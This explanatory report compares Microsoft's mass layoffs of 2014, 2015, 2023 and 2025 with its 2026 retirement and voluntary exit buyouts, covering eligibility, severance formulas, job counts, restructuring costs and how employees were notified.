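# Microsoft's 2026 Voluntary Exit Offer compared with its past mass layoffs

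## Layoffs, buyouts and the six rounds compared

On 26 October 2026, Microsoft introduced the Voluntary Exit Offer, which promised pay and benefits to about 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and India if they chose to leave. The company had 223,000 employees at the end of June, and Millward (2026) calculated in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* that the offer reached about 27 percent of them.

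Microsoft had made large reductions before, in which it chose who left. It cut about 18,000 jobs in July 2014, 10,000 in January 2023 and about 15,000 during 2025, according to *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026). Two more rounds came in 2026 before the October offer: a retirement scheme in the spring and more job cuts in July.

Each of these rounds is either a layoff or a buyout. In a layoff, the employer ends jobs for business reasons, and the employees have no say. A buyout is an offer of money and benefits to employees who agree to leave. News reports often call both "cuts", which hides most of their differences. Those differences are easier to see from the position of a single employee, such as an invented 42-year-old engineer who works on Windows near Seattle and has been at Microsoft for eight years.

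### The engineer in a layoff

In a layoff, executives decide which parts of the business will shrink, and managers then decide whose jobs to cut. Moran, an employment lawyer, told Fortune (2026) that an employer has to evaluate each employee's skills and performance to limit the risk of lawsuits. An engineer takes no part in these decisions. She may lose her job even if she is good at it, because the company no longer wants the work done or wants fewer people doing it.

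A laid-off engineer receives notice that her job is ending, and she cannot decline. The rest of the company may hear on the same day. On 6 July 2026, Microsoft's chief people officer, Amy Coleman, told all staff in *The latest in our company transformation* that the company was eliminating around 4,800 roles "today". At best, the engineer finds another job at Microsoft. Coleman wrote that the company had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year, but the company also decides whether it has a new role for her.

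A laid-off employee can turn down severance, the pay and benefits an employer gives a departing employee, usually in return for a signed promise not to bring legal claims. If she refuses to sign, she still loses the job and usually goes without the money, but she keeps her right to sue. According to a Microsoft spokesperson in OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026), the company's standard package varies by country and typically includes base pay for a period that depends on length of service, some stock, health care and help finding the next job.

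Stock can be a large part of what a technology worker earns. Microsoft grants employees shares that become theirs in stages, on a schedule known as stock vesting. Suppose the engineer was granted 400 shares two years ago, with 100 vesting each year. She now owns 200, and the other 200 would normally lapse when she left. If her severance lets vesting continue for another twelve months, she receives 100 of those and loses the last 100. Two people with the same salary and the same number of weeks' pay can therefore leave with very different sums.

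### The engineer in a buyout

In a buyout, the company also acts first, by deciding which employees may choose whether to leave. Eligible employees received an email on 26 October with a link to the details of their own offer, according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft offers ‘voluntary exit offer’ for thousands of employees* (2026). Whether the engineer received an offer depended on her team and level. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft buyouts* that business leaders chose which teams took part and that individual performance played no role. The Windows group took part, so she meets the team requirement.

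A level is Microsoft's internal grade. Levels start at 59 for new entrants, and the October offer went up to level 70, which includes general managers and some vice presidents. The engineer, assumed here to be at level 64, is well within that limit. She is in the eligible pool, which includes everyone who may accept a buyout, whether or not they do.

She was not eligible for Microsoft's spring buyout, the Voluntary Retirement Program, which was for US employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. Hers add up to 50. A colleague of 55 with fifteen years at the company would just have qualified if he was at level 67 or below and not on a sales incentive plan. The October offer dropped the age and service requirement, which is the main reason its pool was so much larger.

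Unlike in the layoff, the engineer can now ignore the email and keep working. If she accepts, she signs a separation agreement and leaves on 31 December. Avier Advisors, a financial planning firm, has published a timeline and pay formula for the US version of the offer, as reported in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026). The formula is two weeks of base pay for every six months of service, with a minimum of eight weeks and a maximum of 39. With eight years of service, the engineer would get 32 weeks. She would also have seven days after signing to change her mind. Microsoft has not made these terms public, so they are best read as a well-informed outside account.

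Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer*, reports that Microsoft has said the October package is equivalent to its standard severance. If the engineer were laid off on the same day, she could expect roughly the same money, so the main difference for her is who makes the decision. Microsoft made the spring programme more generous to attract takers. Its cash payments ran over the same range of eight to 39 weeks, but it also offered up to five years of continued health coverage, according to an internal summary that GeekWire saw.

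A buyout offer comes with no promise about later layoffs. An employee who turns it down and stays in October may still lose her job the following summer, on terms she can't know in advance.

She could also resign to join another company when no layoff or buyout is under way. This kind of departure is called attrition, and she receives no severance for it. Attrition makes a buyout's effect harder to measure, because some of the people who take the money were about to resign anyway. Coleman pitched the October offer at employees "who may be considering a future outside the company", which comes close to describing that group.

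### Six rounds and what their numbers count

The table lists the six rounds. The spring 2026 figure comes from Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), which also quotes a person familiar with the planning as saying that Microsoft had never done buyouts on such a scale.

| Date | Type | Headline number | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Layoff | 18,000 | Jobs cut | John |
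| January 2023 | Layoff | 10,000 | Jobs cut | John |
| 2025, chiefly May and July | Layoffs | About 15,000 | Jobs cut, added up over the year | John; Millward |
| Spring 2026 | Buyout (Voluntary Retirement Program) | About 8,750 | US employees who could choose to leave | Bloomberg |
| July 2026 | Layoff | About 4,800 | Jobs cut | Coleman |
| October 2026 | Buyout (Voluntary Exit Offer) | About 60,000 | Employees in four countries who may choose to leave | Millward |

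The largest number in the table, 60,000, is the one most likely to mislead. It is the number of people eligible to leave under the October offer, while the 18,000, 10,000 and 15,000 are jobs that Microsoft cut. Comparing 60,000 with 18,000 therefore doesn't show that the 2026 round is more than three times the size of the 2014 one.

The number of departures depends on the take-up rate, which is the share of eligible employees who accept the offer. The October offer does not have a take-up rate yet. Microsoft expects it to be under 5 percent, or fewer than 3,000 people. In early December, before the reported deadline of 9 December, Devadasan could report only that expectation in *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*.

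Of the two earlier rounds of 2026, the spring buyout led to fewer departures than the July layoff of 4,800, although its headline figure was 8,750. That figure is an estimate of how many employees would be eligible, made before the individual offers went out. Bloomberg's source said that about 7 percent of US staff would qualify, and Bloomberg applied that share to the 125,000 people Microsoft employed in the country in June 2025. Coleman put the take-up rate at more than 30 percent, and Millward puts the number of people who retired at around 3,000.

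The layoff figures are also imprecise, though much less so, because they count jobs, and someone whose job is cut may stay at the company. In the memo announcing the 4,800 eliminated roles, Coleman also wrote that Microsoft had moved another 500 employees into new roles that month, without saying whether the two groups overlap. The number of people who left in July 2026 may therefore be somewhat below 4,800. Even so, the number of jobs cut is a fair guide to how many people a layoff removes, while the number eligible for a buyout can't indicate how many will leave until the take-up rate is known.

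### Microsoft's fiscal year

Many of the staff and cost figures in this comparison follow Microsoft's fiscal year, which ends on 30 June and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027, for example, began on 1 July 2026 (Thurrott, *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting*).

The six rounds do not fit neatly within these boundaries. The 15,000 job cuts of calendar 2025 span two fiscal years, since Microsoft announced about 6,000 in May, near the end of fiscal 2025, and about 9,000 in July, at the start of fiscal 2026. The two 2026 rounds that preceded the October offer also fall in different fiscal years. Microsoft planned for the retirement programme to take effect in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI*, while the July layoff came six days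 into fiscal 2027.

Microsoft's headcount of 223,000 is from 30 June 2026, so it still includes the people who lost their jobs on 6 July. Employees who accept the October offer will leave on 31 December, the last day of the second fiscal quarter. The next year-end headcount, for 30 June 2027, will reflect their departure but also six more months of hiring and attrition.

Headcount is a poor measure of a round for the same reason. Microsoft ended fiscal 2026 with 5,000 fewer employees than a year earlier, although the July 2025 layoffs alone cut about 9,000 jobs that fiscal year. Hiring made up much of the difference. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that "they have been hiring while they have been laying people off".

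### What there is to compare

With the counts sorted out, the rounds can answer three questions about what happens when leaving becomes a choice.

One difference is how much control Microsoft has over the number of people who leave. In a layoff, the company sets that number. In a buyout, it decides how many employees are eligible and what to offer them, but they choose whether to leave, so there may be far fewer departures than it wanted or far more. The count also depends on what would have happened without the buyout. Coleman presented the retirement programme as one way Microsoft tries to reduce the need for job cuts, but the same memo announced 4,800 of them, so a buyout may replace only part of a layoff.

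Another difference is who leaves. In a layoff, managers choose and can try to keep the people they value most, but in a buyout employees decide for themselves. This creates a risk of adverse selection, in which the people who accept are those the company most wants to keep. If a competitor wants to hire the engineer offered 32 weeks' pay, for example, she can take the money and start earning a new salary in January, whereas a colleague with no other prospects has good reason to stay. Microsoft has some protection because it decides who is eligible, and it excluded its security teams. However, it included staff working on Copilot, an AI assistant it is unlikely to want to neglect. People who are already thinking of leaving may also be less of a loss than their skills suggest.

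The last question is how Microsoft treats its staff, including those who remain after a round of departures, and how they respond. Moran favors buyouts largely because they let an employer shrink its workforce without telling anyone that their work has fallen short, and because they spare loyal employees the blow of a layoff. The value of this depends on what employees expect to happen if they decline. In July Coleman warned of "more changes ahead" and said other parts of the business would need to make similar ones. Employees who received the October email have that warning to weigh along with the 32 weeks' pay.

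## July 2014: 18,000 jobs, most of them from Nokia's phone business

The earliest of the six rounds was also Microsoft's largest layoff. On 17 July 2014 the company announced plans to cut up to 18,000 jobs over the next year, about 12,500 of them in the phone business it had just bought from the Finnish manufacturer Nokia. In *Microsoft CEO pivots sharply with 18,000 job cut*, Nakashima (2014) described the plan as new chief executive Satya Nadella's sharpest turn yet away from his predecessor, Steve Ballmer.

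### Why July 2014

Microsoft announced the Nokia purchase in September 2013, under Ballmer, and completed it on 25 April 2014, after Nadella had succeeded him in February. The deal was worth about $7 billion, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Cut 7,800 Jobs, Primarily From Its Phone Business*. Microsoft had about 99,000 employees in June 2013, only 6,000 of them in manufacturing and distribution, according to its *Annual Report 2013*. With the Nokia deal, the total rose to 127,000 by June 2014, according to WBUR's *Microsoft To Cut Up To 18,000 Jobs* (2014).

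Nadella therefore inherited a much larger workforce. He gave two reasons for the cut in a memo to all employees, *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture* (Nadella, 2014). One was to achieve the "synergies", or savings from combining the two businesses, that Microsoft had promised when it announced the purchase. The other was "work simplification", which meant fewer layers of management and faster decisions across the whole company. This second aim had little to do with Nokia and accounts for most of the roughly 5,500 job cuts outside the phone business.

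Phones also had a smaller role at Microsoft than at Nokia. Stephen Elop, Nokia's former chief executive, who now ran Microsoft's devices group, explained this to his staff the same day in a message that the Associated Press published as *Memo from Microsoft exec Elop announcing job cuts*. He wrote that making phones had been a goal in itself at Nokia, while at Microsoft every device was supposed to show off the company's software and services at an acceptable cost. A phone division with that narrower purpose needs fewer people, even in jobs that don't duplicate anyone else's.

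Investors and staff had expected cuts, but not on this scale, according to MPR News' *Microsoft to cut up to 18,000 jobs over next year* (2014). Microsoft planned to finish the cuts by 30 June 2015, the end of its fiscal year, so the whole cost would fall in fiscal 2015.

### How Microsoft decided whose jobs to cut

The 18,000 jobs were about 14 percent of the workforce, but the cuts fell much more heavily on former Nokia employees. The 12,500 Nokia jobs were half the number of employees Microsoft had added in the acquisition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft to cut up to 18,000 jobs* (2014). That implies that about 25,000 people had come from Nokia and that the other 5,500 cuts were about 5 percent of the remaining workforce of around 102,000. A former Nokia employee was roughly nine times as likely to lose a job as a colleague elsewhere in Microsoft.

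In the phone business, people's job prospects depended heavily on where they worked. Elop planned to merge two units, Smart Devices and Mobile Phones. In Finland, he would concentrate phone engineering in Salo and Tampere and wind it down in Oulu, so an engineer in Oulu could have worse prospects than an equally capable one in Tampere. Engineering teams in Beijing and San Diego would shrink. Phone production would move mainly to Hanoi, and Microsoft would leave its site in Komárom, Hungary, in stages. The Surface tablet and Xbox console teams could expect little change because Elop had reorganised them earlier that year.

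In the rest of the company, Nadella wanted to remove layers of management and give each remaining manager more people to supervise. A hypothetical group of 64 engineers in teams of four would need 16 managers, four managers above them, and one director, for a total of 21 managers in three layers. If each manager supervised eight people instead, the group would need only eight managers and one director, eliminating 12 management jobs and one layer.

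The cuts also targeted staff other than managers. The Los Angeles Times reported that those outside the Nokia business would fall in sales, marketing and engineering. Nadella wrote that Microsoft was modernising its engineering processes and would expect different things of each engineering discipline, though he didn't name the disciplines. He also warned that the changes would affect staff employed by Microsoft's suppliers, but didn't say how many. Microsoft was adding jobs in other areas at the same time.

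Neither memo explains how managers were to choose between two people doing the same job on the same team. The executives' plans set out which sites, units and management layers would shrink, and this determined whether many employees in the phone business kept their jobs. Where a team was losing two of its ten members, managers decided who would go, using criteria that Microsoft did not publish.

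### From 13,000 notices to 19,000 jobs

Microsoft began cutting the first 13,000 positions immediately. Nadella told staff that the vast majority of those losing their jobs would be notified within six months. In its *Form 8-K* (2014), filed with the US securities regulator on the day of the announcement, Microsoft said the work would be substantially complete by 31 December 2014 and finished by 30 June 2015.

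In its later quarterly reports, Microsoft said the layoffs had affected about 13,500 employees by the end of September 2014, about 17,500 by the end of December, and the planned 18,000 by the end of March 2015.

| Date | Employees affected so far | Severance charged so far | Severance paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2014 | About 13,500 | $697 million | $163 million |
| 31 December 2014 | About 17,500 | $739 million | $521 million |
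| 31 March 2015 | About 18,000 | $783 million | $651 million |

Nadella kept his promise about timing, since about 97 percent of the planned total had reached this stage before the end of the year. Not all of these people had left, because the count includes employees who had received notice, had entered into "mutually agreed separations" or held jobs that were under a required consultation. European Union law, for example, requires employers in member states such as Finland and Hungary to consult workers' representatives before large layoffs.

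The agreed separations show that a layoff can include departures the employee consents to. Microsoft did not report how many there were. They may have had little in common with a buyout, because the company had already announced that it was eliminating thousands of jobs, and an employee who refused could have been given notice instead.

Microsoft cut about 1,000 more jobs than its announced maximum of 18,000. In the annual report published with its *Shareholder Letter* of October 2015, the company said it had eliminated about 19,000 positions, including about 13,000 in the Nokia business, and had finished on 30 June as planned. John and many other writers use the planned figure of 18,000. The 6 percent difference is still small for a programme that covered factories and offices in many countries, and it came from Microsoft's own decisions.

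### What the round cost

Microsoft expected the restructuring to cost between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion before tax. It booked $1.3 billion, slightly below the middle of that range. The forecast had two parts:

- Severance and related benefits would cost $750 million to $800 million. The $783 million charged by the end of March 2015 fell inside this narrow range.
- Charges related to assets, such as closing buildings and writing down equipment, would cost $350 million to $800 million. These came to about $500 million.

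Microsoft could forecast severance closely because it had decided how many jobs to cut and what it would pay. By the end of September it had recorded $697 million in severance costs but paid only $163 million. At that point it believed it had recorded nearly all of the severance for the 18,000 jobs, but it added another $86 million over the next six months.

Dividing $783 million by 18,000 jobs gives an average of $43,500 per job. Using the final count of 19,000 gives about $41,000, although Microsoft did not separately report any severance it charged under this plan after March. Neither figure describes a typical package, because the average combines factory workers in Hungary and China with engineers in the United States, whose pay was much higher. Microsoft did not break down the cost by country or type of job.

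### How staff heard the news

Nadella sent his memo at 5 a.m. Pacific time on 17 July. He gave the total of 18,000 job cuts in the second paragraph, then said how many were Nokia jobs and when he expected employees to be notified. He promised severance to everyone who lost a job and, in many locations, help finding a new one. Senior executives were to explain the plans for their own parts of the company later that day, and Nadella invited questions at a meeting the next day.

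Elop's memo to the devices group was received worse. It opened with "Hello there" and discussed strategy, product lines and sites before announcing 12,500 layoffs in the eleventh paragraph. The Week's *Microsoft lays off 12,500 employees via the worst email ever* mocked its 1,100 words of jargon, including the phrase "appropriate financial envelope", and cited a similar attack by Kevin Roose in New York magazine. According to PR Daily's *Microsoft to employees*, the magazine also pointed out that Elop had not thanked employees for their service. PR Daily also quoted Twitter users who were angry about the greeting.

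The criticism of the order and tone is fair. Elop acknowledged that the changes had "very difficult implications" for many people, but the memo contains no thanks, and many of its readers had worked for him at Nokia. It was still more useful than its critics allowed, because employees in Oulu or Komárom could learn from it that the company intended to wind down work there, while Nadella's memo named no sites. Elop's awkward repetition of "we plan to" may also have had a legal purpose, since employers in some countries have to consult staff before making a final decision on job cuts.

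Most people who were going to lose their jobs would hear within six months, so an employee at a site that was shrinking rather than closing could spend the rest of 2014 not knowing whether to look for other work. Better writing would not have shortened that wait. Elop promised town hall meetings and more details over the following weeks. The critics were journalists and members of the public, so their reaction is weak evidence of how employees took the news.

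### The phone cuts of 2015

On 8 July 2015, eight days after the 2014 round's completion date, Nadella announced up to 7,800 more job cuts, mostly in the phone business, as reported in MacRumors' *Microsoft to Lay Off 7,800 Employees 'Primarily' in its Phone Business* (2015). Microsoft's management had approved the new plan in June, before the 2014 round formally ended, and the company expected to complete it by 30 June 2016.

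The reason was weak phone sales. Microsoft said the business missed its unit and revenue targets in the first half of 2015 and made less profit than planned on the phones it sold. Elop had planned to build volume with cheaper Lumia phones, which always risked thin margins, but sales volume fell short too. Nadella now gave up on growing phones as a standalone business. In a memo Microsoft published, he said the new aim was a wider family of Windows devices that would include phones.

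Microsoft also reduced the value of the Nokia business in its accounts by $7.5 billion, more than the approximate price of the deal. Most of the reduction was goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. The write-down and restructuring charges contributed to a quarterly operating loss of $2.1 billion, which Microsoft (2015) reported that July.

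The restructuring charge for the new plan was $780 million, compared with $1.3 billion for the much larger 2014 round. Severance appears to have cost more per job under the new plan. Microsoft's severance charges for fiscal 2015 totaled $1,308 million, of which $783 million had been booked by March. Nearly all of the remaining $525 million must belong to the new plan, or roughly $65,000 for each of the 7,800 jobs cut. A larger share of engineers and other professionals would explain the difference, but Microsoft did not publish a breakdown of the jobs.

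The second round shows the limits of the control a layoff gives an employer. Microsoft carried out the 2014 cuts on schedule, at the expected cost and close to the planned number. But it had chosen that number on the assumption that a smaller phone business would succeed, and within a year it no longer believed this. If nearly all of the 7,800 jobs in the second round were in the phone business, the two plans together covered about 20,800 phone jobs, compared with the about 25,000 people who had joined from Nokia in April 2014. Former Nokia employees who survived the first round had about another year in their jobs before Microsoft announced the second.

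## January 2023: 10,000 jobs after the pandemic hiring

On 18 January 2023, Nadella announced what was then the second-largest layoff in Microsoft's history. In a memo to staff, *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* (Nadella, 2023), he wrote that the company would cut 10,000 jobs, or less than 5 percent of its workforce, by the end of the third quarter of fiscal 2023 on 31 March. Microsoft had 221,000 employees, including 122,000 in the United States, according to Axios' *Microsoft cuts nearly 900 Seattle-area workers* (2023). The cuts therefore amounted to about 4.5 percent of the workforce, compared with 14 percent in the 2014 layoffs.

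On Microsoft's earnings call six days after announcing the cut, chief financial officer Amy Hood told investors that headcount at the end of December was 19 percent higher than a year before. About 6 points of that came from buying Nuance and Xandr, and the rest from hiring. That growth amounted to around 35,000 people, so the layoff reversed less than a third of it.

Microsoft had already made smaller cuts in July and October 2022, GeekWire reported, though after the July cuts it still planned to add staff. By the last quarter of 2022, its headcount was growing by less than 1 percent.

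### Slower spending and a bet on AI

Nadella gave three reasons. Customers who had spent heavily on technology during the pandemic were trying to get more out of what they had bought. Organisations everywhere were cautious because of a recession or the fear of one. And advances in AI were creating "the next major wave of computing", and Microsoft wanted to invest in it.

In its regulatory filing that day, Microsoft attributed the cuts to "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer priorities" and mentioned AI only in the attached copy of the memo. AI had more to do with where Microsoft would spend next. Nadella wrote that the company would keep hiring in "key strategic areas", and five days later it announced the next phase of its agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

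The company's results support the claim that costs had grown faster than sales. Microsoft (2023) reported that revenue grew by only 2 percent in the quarter to December 2022. Operating expenses rose by 11 percent, even without the cost of the layoff. Revenue from Windows licences sold to PC makers and revenue from the company's own devices each fell by 39 percent. Hood also said that business had weakened through December, including slower growth in customers' use of Azure, the company's cloud service.

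Microsoft was still highly profitable, with net income of $16.4 billion for the quarter, and Azure revenue grew 31 percent. It could have afforded to keep the 10,000 people but cut their jobs to protect its margins. Nadella described the problem as one for the whole industry. In an interview in Davos just before the announcement, he predicted "some amount of normalization in demand" after the pandemic (Bass, Day and Soper, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon just began cutting 28,000 jobs combined*). Amazon began notifying employees of its own cuts on the same day as Microsoft.

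### A $1.2 billion charge, two-thirds of it severance

Microsoft announced a charge of $1.2 billion, which covered more than the layoff. The exact figure was $1,171 million before tax:

- Severance accounted for $800 million.
- The other $371 million covered changes to the hardware range and the cost of consolidating office leases. Microsoft did not publish separate figures for these.

The hardware part was an impairment, meaning Microsoft reduced the value of assets in its accounts. The company did not name the products. The lease costs came from fitting more employees into fewer buildings. For example, The Columbian reported that Microsoft chose not to renew its lease at City Center Plaza in Bellevue, near Seattle.

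Dividing the $800 million by 10,000 jobs gives an average of $80,000, and *Layoffs cost companies billions* (Confino, 2023) gives the same figure. Dividing the whole charge by 10,000 would give $117,000, which overstates the cost of departing employees because it includes hardware and offices. Confino's averages for other companies were about $64,000 at Amazon, $89,000 at Meta and at least $158,000 at Alphabet, Google's parent company. These comparisons are rough because each company decides what to include in its severance costs.

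The $80,000 average is nearly twice the $43,500 of the 2014 round, partly because pay had risen and the 2023 cuts fell on a workforce with far more engineers and office staff. Many of the people who lost jobs in 2014 worked in Nokia's phone factories.

The $800 million was also an estimate. Microsoft recorded it in the quarter that ended on 31 December 2022, before it sent the first notices.

### What laid-off employees received

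Nadella's memo listed five benefits for laid-off staff in the United States but didn't give a formula for severance pay. The terms Microsoft gave about 1,000 employees in a smaller layoff shortly before offer a clue. Confino (2022) described them in *Google employees join the more than 120,000 tech workers laid off*.

| Benefit | January 2023, as promised by Nadella | Earlier cut of about 1,000 jobs, as reported by Confino |
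|---|---|---|
| Severance pay | "Above-market", with no formula | One week's pay for every six months of service |
| Health cover | Six months | Six months of premiums, including for dependents |
| Stock | Six months of continued vesting | Six months of continued vesting |
| Career help | "Career transition services", with no length given | 16 weeks of job placement services |
| Notice | 60 days, whether or not the law required it | Not reported |

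The health and stock terms match, so Microsoft may have used the same pay formula in January 2023, but the memo doesn't confirm it. Under that formula, the hypothetical engineer with eight years of service would have received 16 weeks' pay, half of what she would get under the formula reported for the October 2026 offer.

If a laid-off employee had 200 unvested shares due to vest in equal quarterly batches over two years, six more months of vesting would have given her 50 shares, and she would have lost the other 150.

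All five benefits were limited to employees who worked in the United States and were eligible for company benefits. For everyone else, Nadella promised only that benefits would "align with the employment laws in each country". About 99,000 people, or 45 percent of the workforce, worked outside the United States, and their terms could be better or worse depending on local law. The stock benefit was worth nothing to employees without unvested shares.

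The promise of 60 days' notice mattered most to US employees not covered by the notice law, which applies to many large layoffs but not every job cut. Neowin's *Microsoft lays off 689 people from its Seattle-area offices* reported that the package included two months of severance pay. Neowin may have confused this with the notice period, since Nadella listed notice and severance separately.

### Ten weeks of notices

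On 18 January, Nadella told staff that some notifications would go out that day. The rest followed in stages until the end of March. Microsoft did not publish a schedule, but Washington state, where it is based, requires employers to report large layoffs. LayoffTracker, a website that collects these reports, lists four for the Seattle area between January and March.

| Notice date | Jobs cut | Running total | Date the layoffs took effect |
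|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | 878 | 878 | 20 March |
| 9 February | 617 | 1,495 | 10 April |
| 6 March | 689 | 2,184 | 5 May |
| 27 March | 559 | 2,743 | 26 May |

Microsoft told GeekWire that the February cuts were part of the 10,000, and confirmed the same about both March rounds. The Seattle area therefore accounted for about 27 percent of the planned total. Neither Microsoft nor the state reported where the other 7,250 or so jobs were.

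In each case, the layoffs took effect 60 or 61 days after the notice, in line with Nadella's promise. Microsoft's March deadline applied to giving notice. Only the first 878 of these 2,743 people had left by 31 March. The other two-thirds had received notice but were still employees, and the last of them stayed until 26 May, so a headcount taken at the end of March would have missed many of the departures.

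Microsoft spread the notices over nearly ten weeks, so an employee who heard nothing on 18 January knew that thousands more were coming but not whether she would get one. The wait was shorter than in 2014, when Microsoft took up to six months to notify most of the people affected, but employees had less information. Elop had named the sites that would shrink in 2014, whereas Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft declined to answer questions about where the 2023 layoffs would be concentrated.

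### The groups that lost jobs

Microsoft confirmed little about which teams it was cutting. After the 6 March layoff notices, it told GeekWire only that the affected employees came from a mix of levels, functions, teams and places. Most of what is known about specific groups comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

Hardware was among the first areas to shrink. Bass and colleagues reported in January that HoloLens, a headset that displays digital images over the wearer's surroundings, was losing staff after Congress declined to fund work on a version for the US Army that year. In February, Microsoft cut much of the HoloLens hardware team and jobs in its Surface computer business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Cuts HoloLens, Surface, Xbox Jobs as Layoffs Continue* (2023). The cuts put future HoloLens models in doubt. Microsoft responded that there were "no changes to HoloLens 2",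 the model then on sale, which left open whether it would make another.

In the gaming division, the January cuts reached Bethesda Game Studios, which was making *Starfield*, and 343 Industries, which had made *Halo Infinite*. The February cuts reached Xbox marketing. The evidence for the February cuts is firmer than anonymous sources because Xbox chief Phil Spencer emailed employees about them. Business Standard's *Microsoft cuts jobs in HoloLens, Surface, Xbox as layoffs continue* reports that Bloomberg saw the email, in which Spencer did not specify the teams.

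The cuts also affected growing businesses. Neowin, citing a reporter at The Verge, listed Visual Studio for Mac, a programming tool, among the groups affected in early March. At the end of the month, Microsoft cut jobs in its security division, which Insider first reported and GeekWire independently confirmed. Nadella had told investors in January that security had brought in more than $20 billion over the previous year. Microsoft would exclude its security teams from the October 2026 offer.

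Nadella's explanation fits the cuts in devices well, since sales had fallen sharply, but it fits those in security less well because sales there were still growing. Microsoft may have cut security jobs because managers thought particular teams were too large or their projects less promising, but it didn't publish its criteria. Without job counts for each group, it is also impossible to calculate how much more likely hardware employees were to lose their jobs than other employees, a comparison the 2014 figures allow for Nokia.

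### More cuts after the deadline

On 9 May, Microsoft reported another 158 job cuts in Redmond, effective 26 May, according to LayoffTracker. Because the cuts took effect only 17 days after the report, Microsoft may have told these employees before it told the state, or it may have given them less than the 60 days' notice it had promised in January. They left on the same date as the group notified on 27 March, so they could also have been a late addition to the 10,000.

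Another round came on 10 July, ten days into fiscal 2024. Microsoft notified Washington State of 276 job cuts in Redmond and Bellevue, effective 8 September, according to LayoffTracker. Layoff Alert's *Microsoft Layoffs* also lists 40 cuts in Mountain View, California, that month, in two entries one day apart that are probably duplicates. Counting those 40 once, the cuts in the two states total 316. The full round may have been larger, since these figures cover only places where Microsoft filed a notice.

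Microsoft often cuts jobs in July. It also announced or made cuts in July of 2014, 2015, 2022, 2025 and 2026. So an employee who still had her job in March 2023 had some reason to expect more cuts that summer, even though Nadella had given an end date for the 10,000 layoffs.

### No raises for salaried staff

Between the March notices and the July cuts, Microsoft also reduced planned spending on its remaining staff. Robison (2023) reports in *Leaked email from Microsoft CEO says salaried staff will not get raises* that Nadella emailed employees on 10 May to say full-time salaried staff would not get a raise that year, though some hourly workers would. The promotion budget stayed the same, but the company would cut spending on bonuses and stock awards back towards its usual level after an unusually generous year. Nadella and other senior leaders would also receive smaller performance bonuses.

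A year before the 2023 pay freeze, Microsoft had said it would nearly double its budget for merit-based raises and increase the range of annual stock awards by at least 25 percent for employees up to senior director, GeekWire reported. Part of the freeze can therefore be seen as taking back an exceptional increase. But Microsoft had just reported a quarterly profit of $18.3 billion, up 9 percent, which made the economic explanation harder for staff to accept than it had been in January. Many other employers were also still raising pay, according to Mayer (2023), in *Microsoft Is Skipping Pay Raises This Year*.

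Some employees were angry. Robison (2023) reported in *Microsoft CMO tells employees the stock price is the ‘most important lever’* that chief marketing officer Chris Capossela told them the best way to get a raise was to increase the company's stock price. He had sold $4.4 million of Microsoft stock that month. His argument had some basis for the many employees who owned stock, which had risen 29 percent since the start of the year, but it offered little to those whose pay was mostly salary.

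Weeks later, Nadella called the fiscal year a "landmark year" in an internal post, and employees objected again. One replied that staff were taking "pay cuts as our company and leadership make record profits", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft workers protest 'landmark year' CEO memo following pay freeze* (2023). Salaries had not fallen in dollars, but rising prices and likely smaller bonuses would leave many employees worse off. Only a handful of comments leaked, so it is unclear how many employees agreed.

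The subject returned in August, when managers normally tell employees how their performance has affected their pay. Nadella had promised in January to "act transparently", but Fortune (2023) obtained the guidance given to managers for these conversations and called it a "transparency U-turn", because the small awards were so closely tied to budget cuts.

The layoff cut less than 5 percent of the workforce, while the freeze affected nearly all remaining salaried staff. The freeze may also have led some of them to resign without the severance their laid-off colleagues had received a few months earlier.

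## 2025: about 15,000 jobs in several rounds

In 2025 Microsoft made large cuts in May and July and smaller ones in June, August and September. It did not announce a total or a deadline, although Nadella had given both at the start of the 2014 and 2023 layoffs. For the two large rounds, Microsoft told the Associated Press only what percentage of its workforce it was cutting. Reporters calculated the number of jobs from those percentages and added them up.

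### How the 15,000 adds up

On 13 May, Microsoft began laying off nearly 3 percent of its workforce, or about 6,000 people, according to Fortune's *Microsoft largest mass layoff in years* (2025). On 2 July, it began laying off just under 4 percent, or about 9,000 people, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Microsoft's largest layoff in years hits Xbox gaming, sales and other divisions*. Both percentages are based on the 228,000 people Microsoft employed in June 2024. These two rounds make up the 15,000 total. The table adds the smaller cuts, using state notices collected by Layoff Alert.

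| 2025 | Jobs worldwide | Jobs in Washington State | Part of the 15,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (dismissals for performance) | About 2,000 | No figure | No |
| May | About 6,000 | 1,985 | Yes |
| June | At least 305 | 305 | Only in "more than 15,000" |
| July | About 9,000 | 830 | Yes |
| August and September | At least 82 | 82 | No |

Some outlets write "more than 15,000" mainly because they include the June cuts. Windows Central's *Microsoft's layoffs to top 9,000 people, impacting around 4% of the firm's* (2025) gives a total of 15,300, which matches the two large rounds plus the 305 jobs in Redmond. The May figure may also be low. A spokesperson said that round could affect up to 3 percent of staff, which Halverson, in *Microsoft cuts 1,985 WA workers*, calculated as more than 6,800 people. If both large rounds reached their upper percentage limits, they would total almost 16,000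 jobs, not counting the June cuts.

These totals exclude the January dismissals. Windows Central mentions those 2,000 dismissals but does not include them in its count of 15,300. Adding them would bring the year's involuntary departures to about 17,300.

### January: dismissals for poor performance

In January Microsoft dismissed less than 1 percent of its workforce for poor performance, according to Newsio's *Microsoft laying off about 9000 employees in latest round of cuts* (2025). Singh's *Behind Microsoft's push for performance* (2025) puts the number at around 2,000. Microsoft made these dismissals because of individual performance, not to shrink a team or a business, though news reports sometimes call them layoffs.

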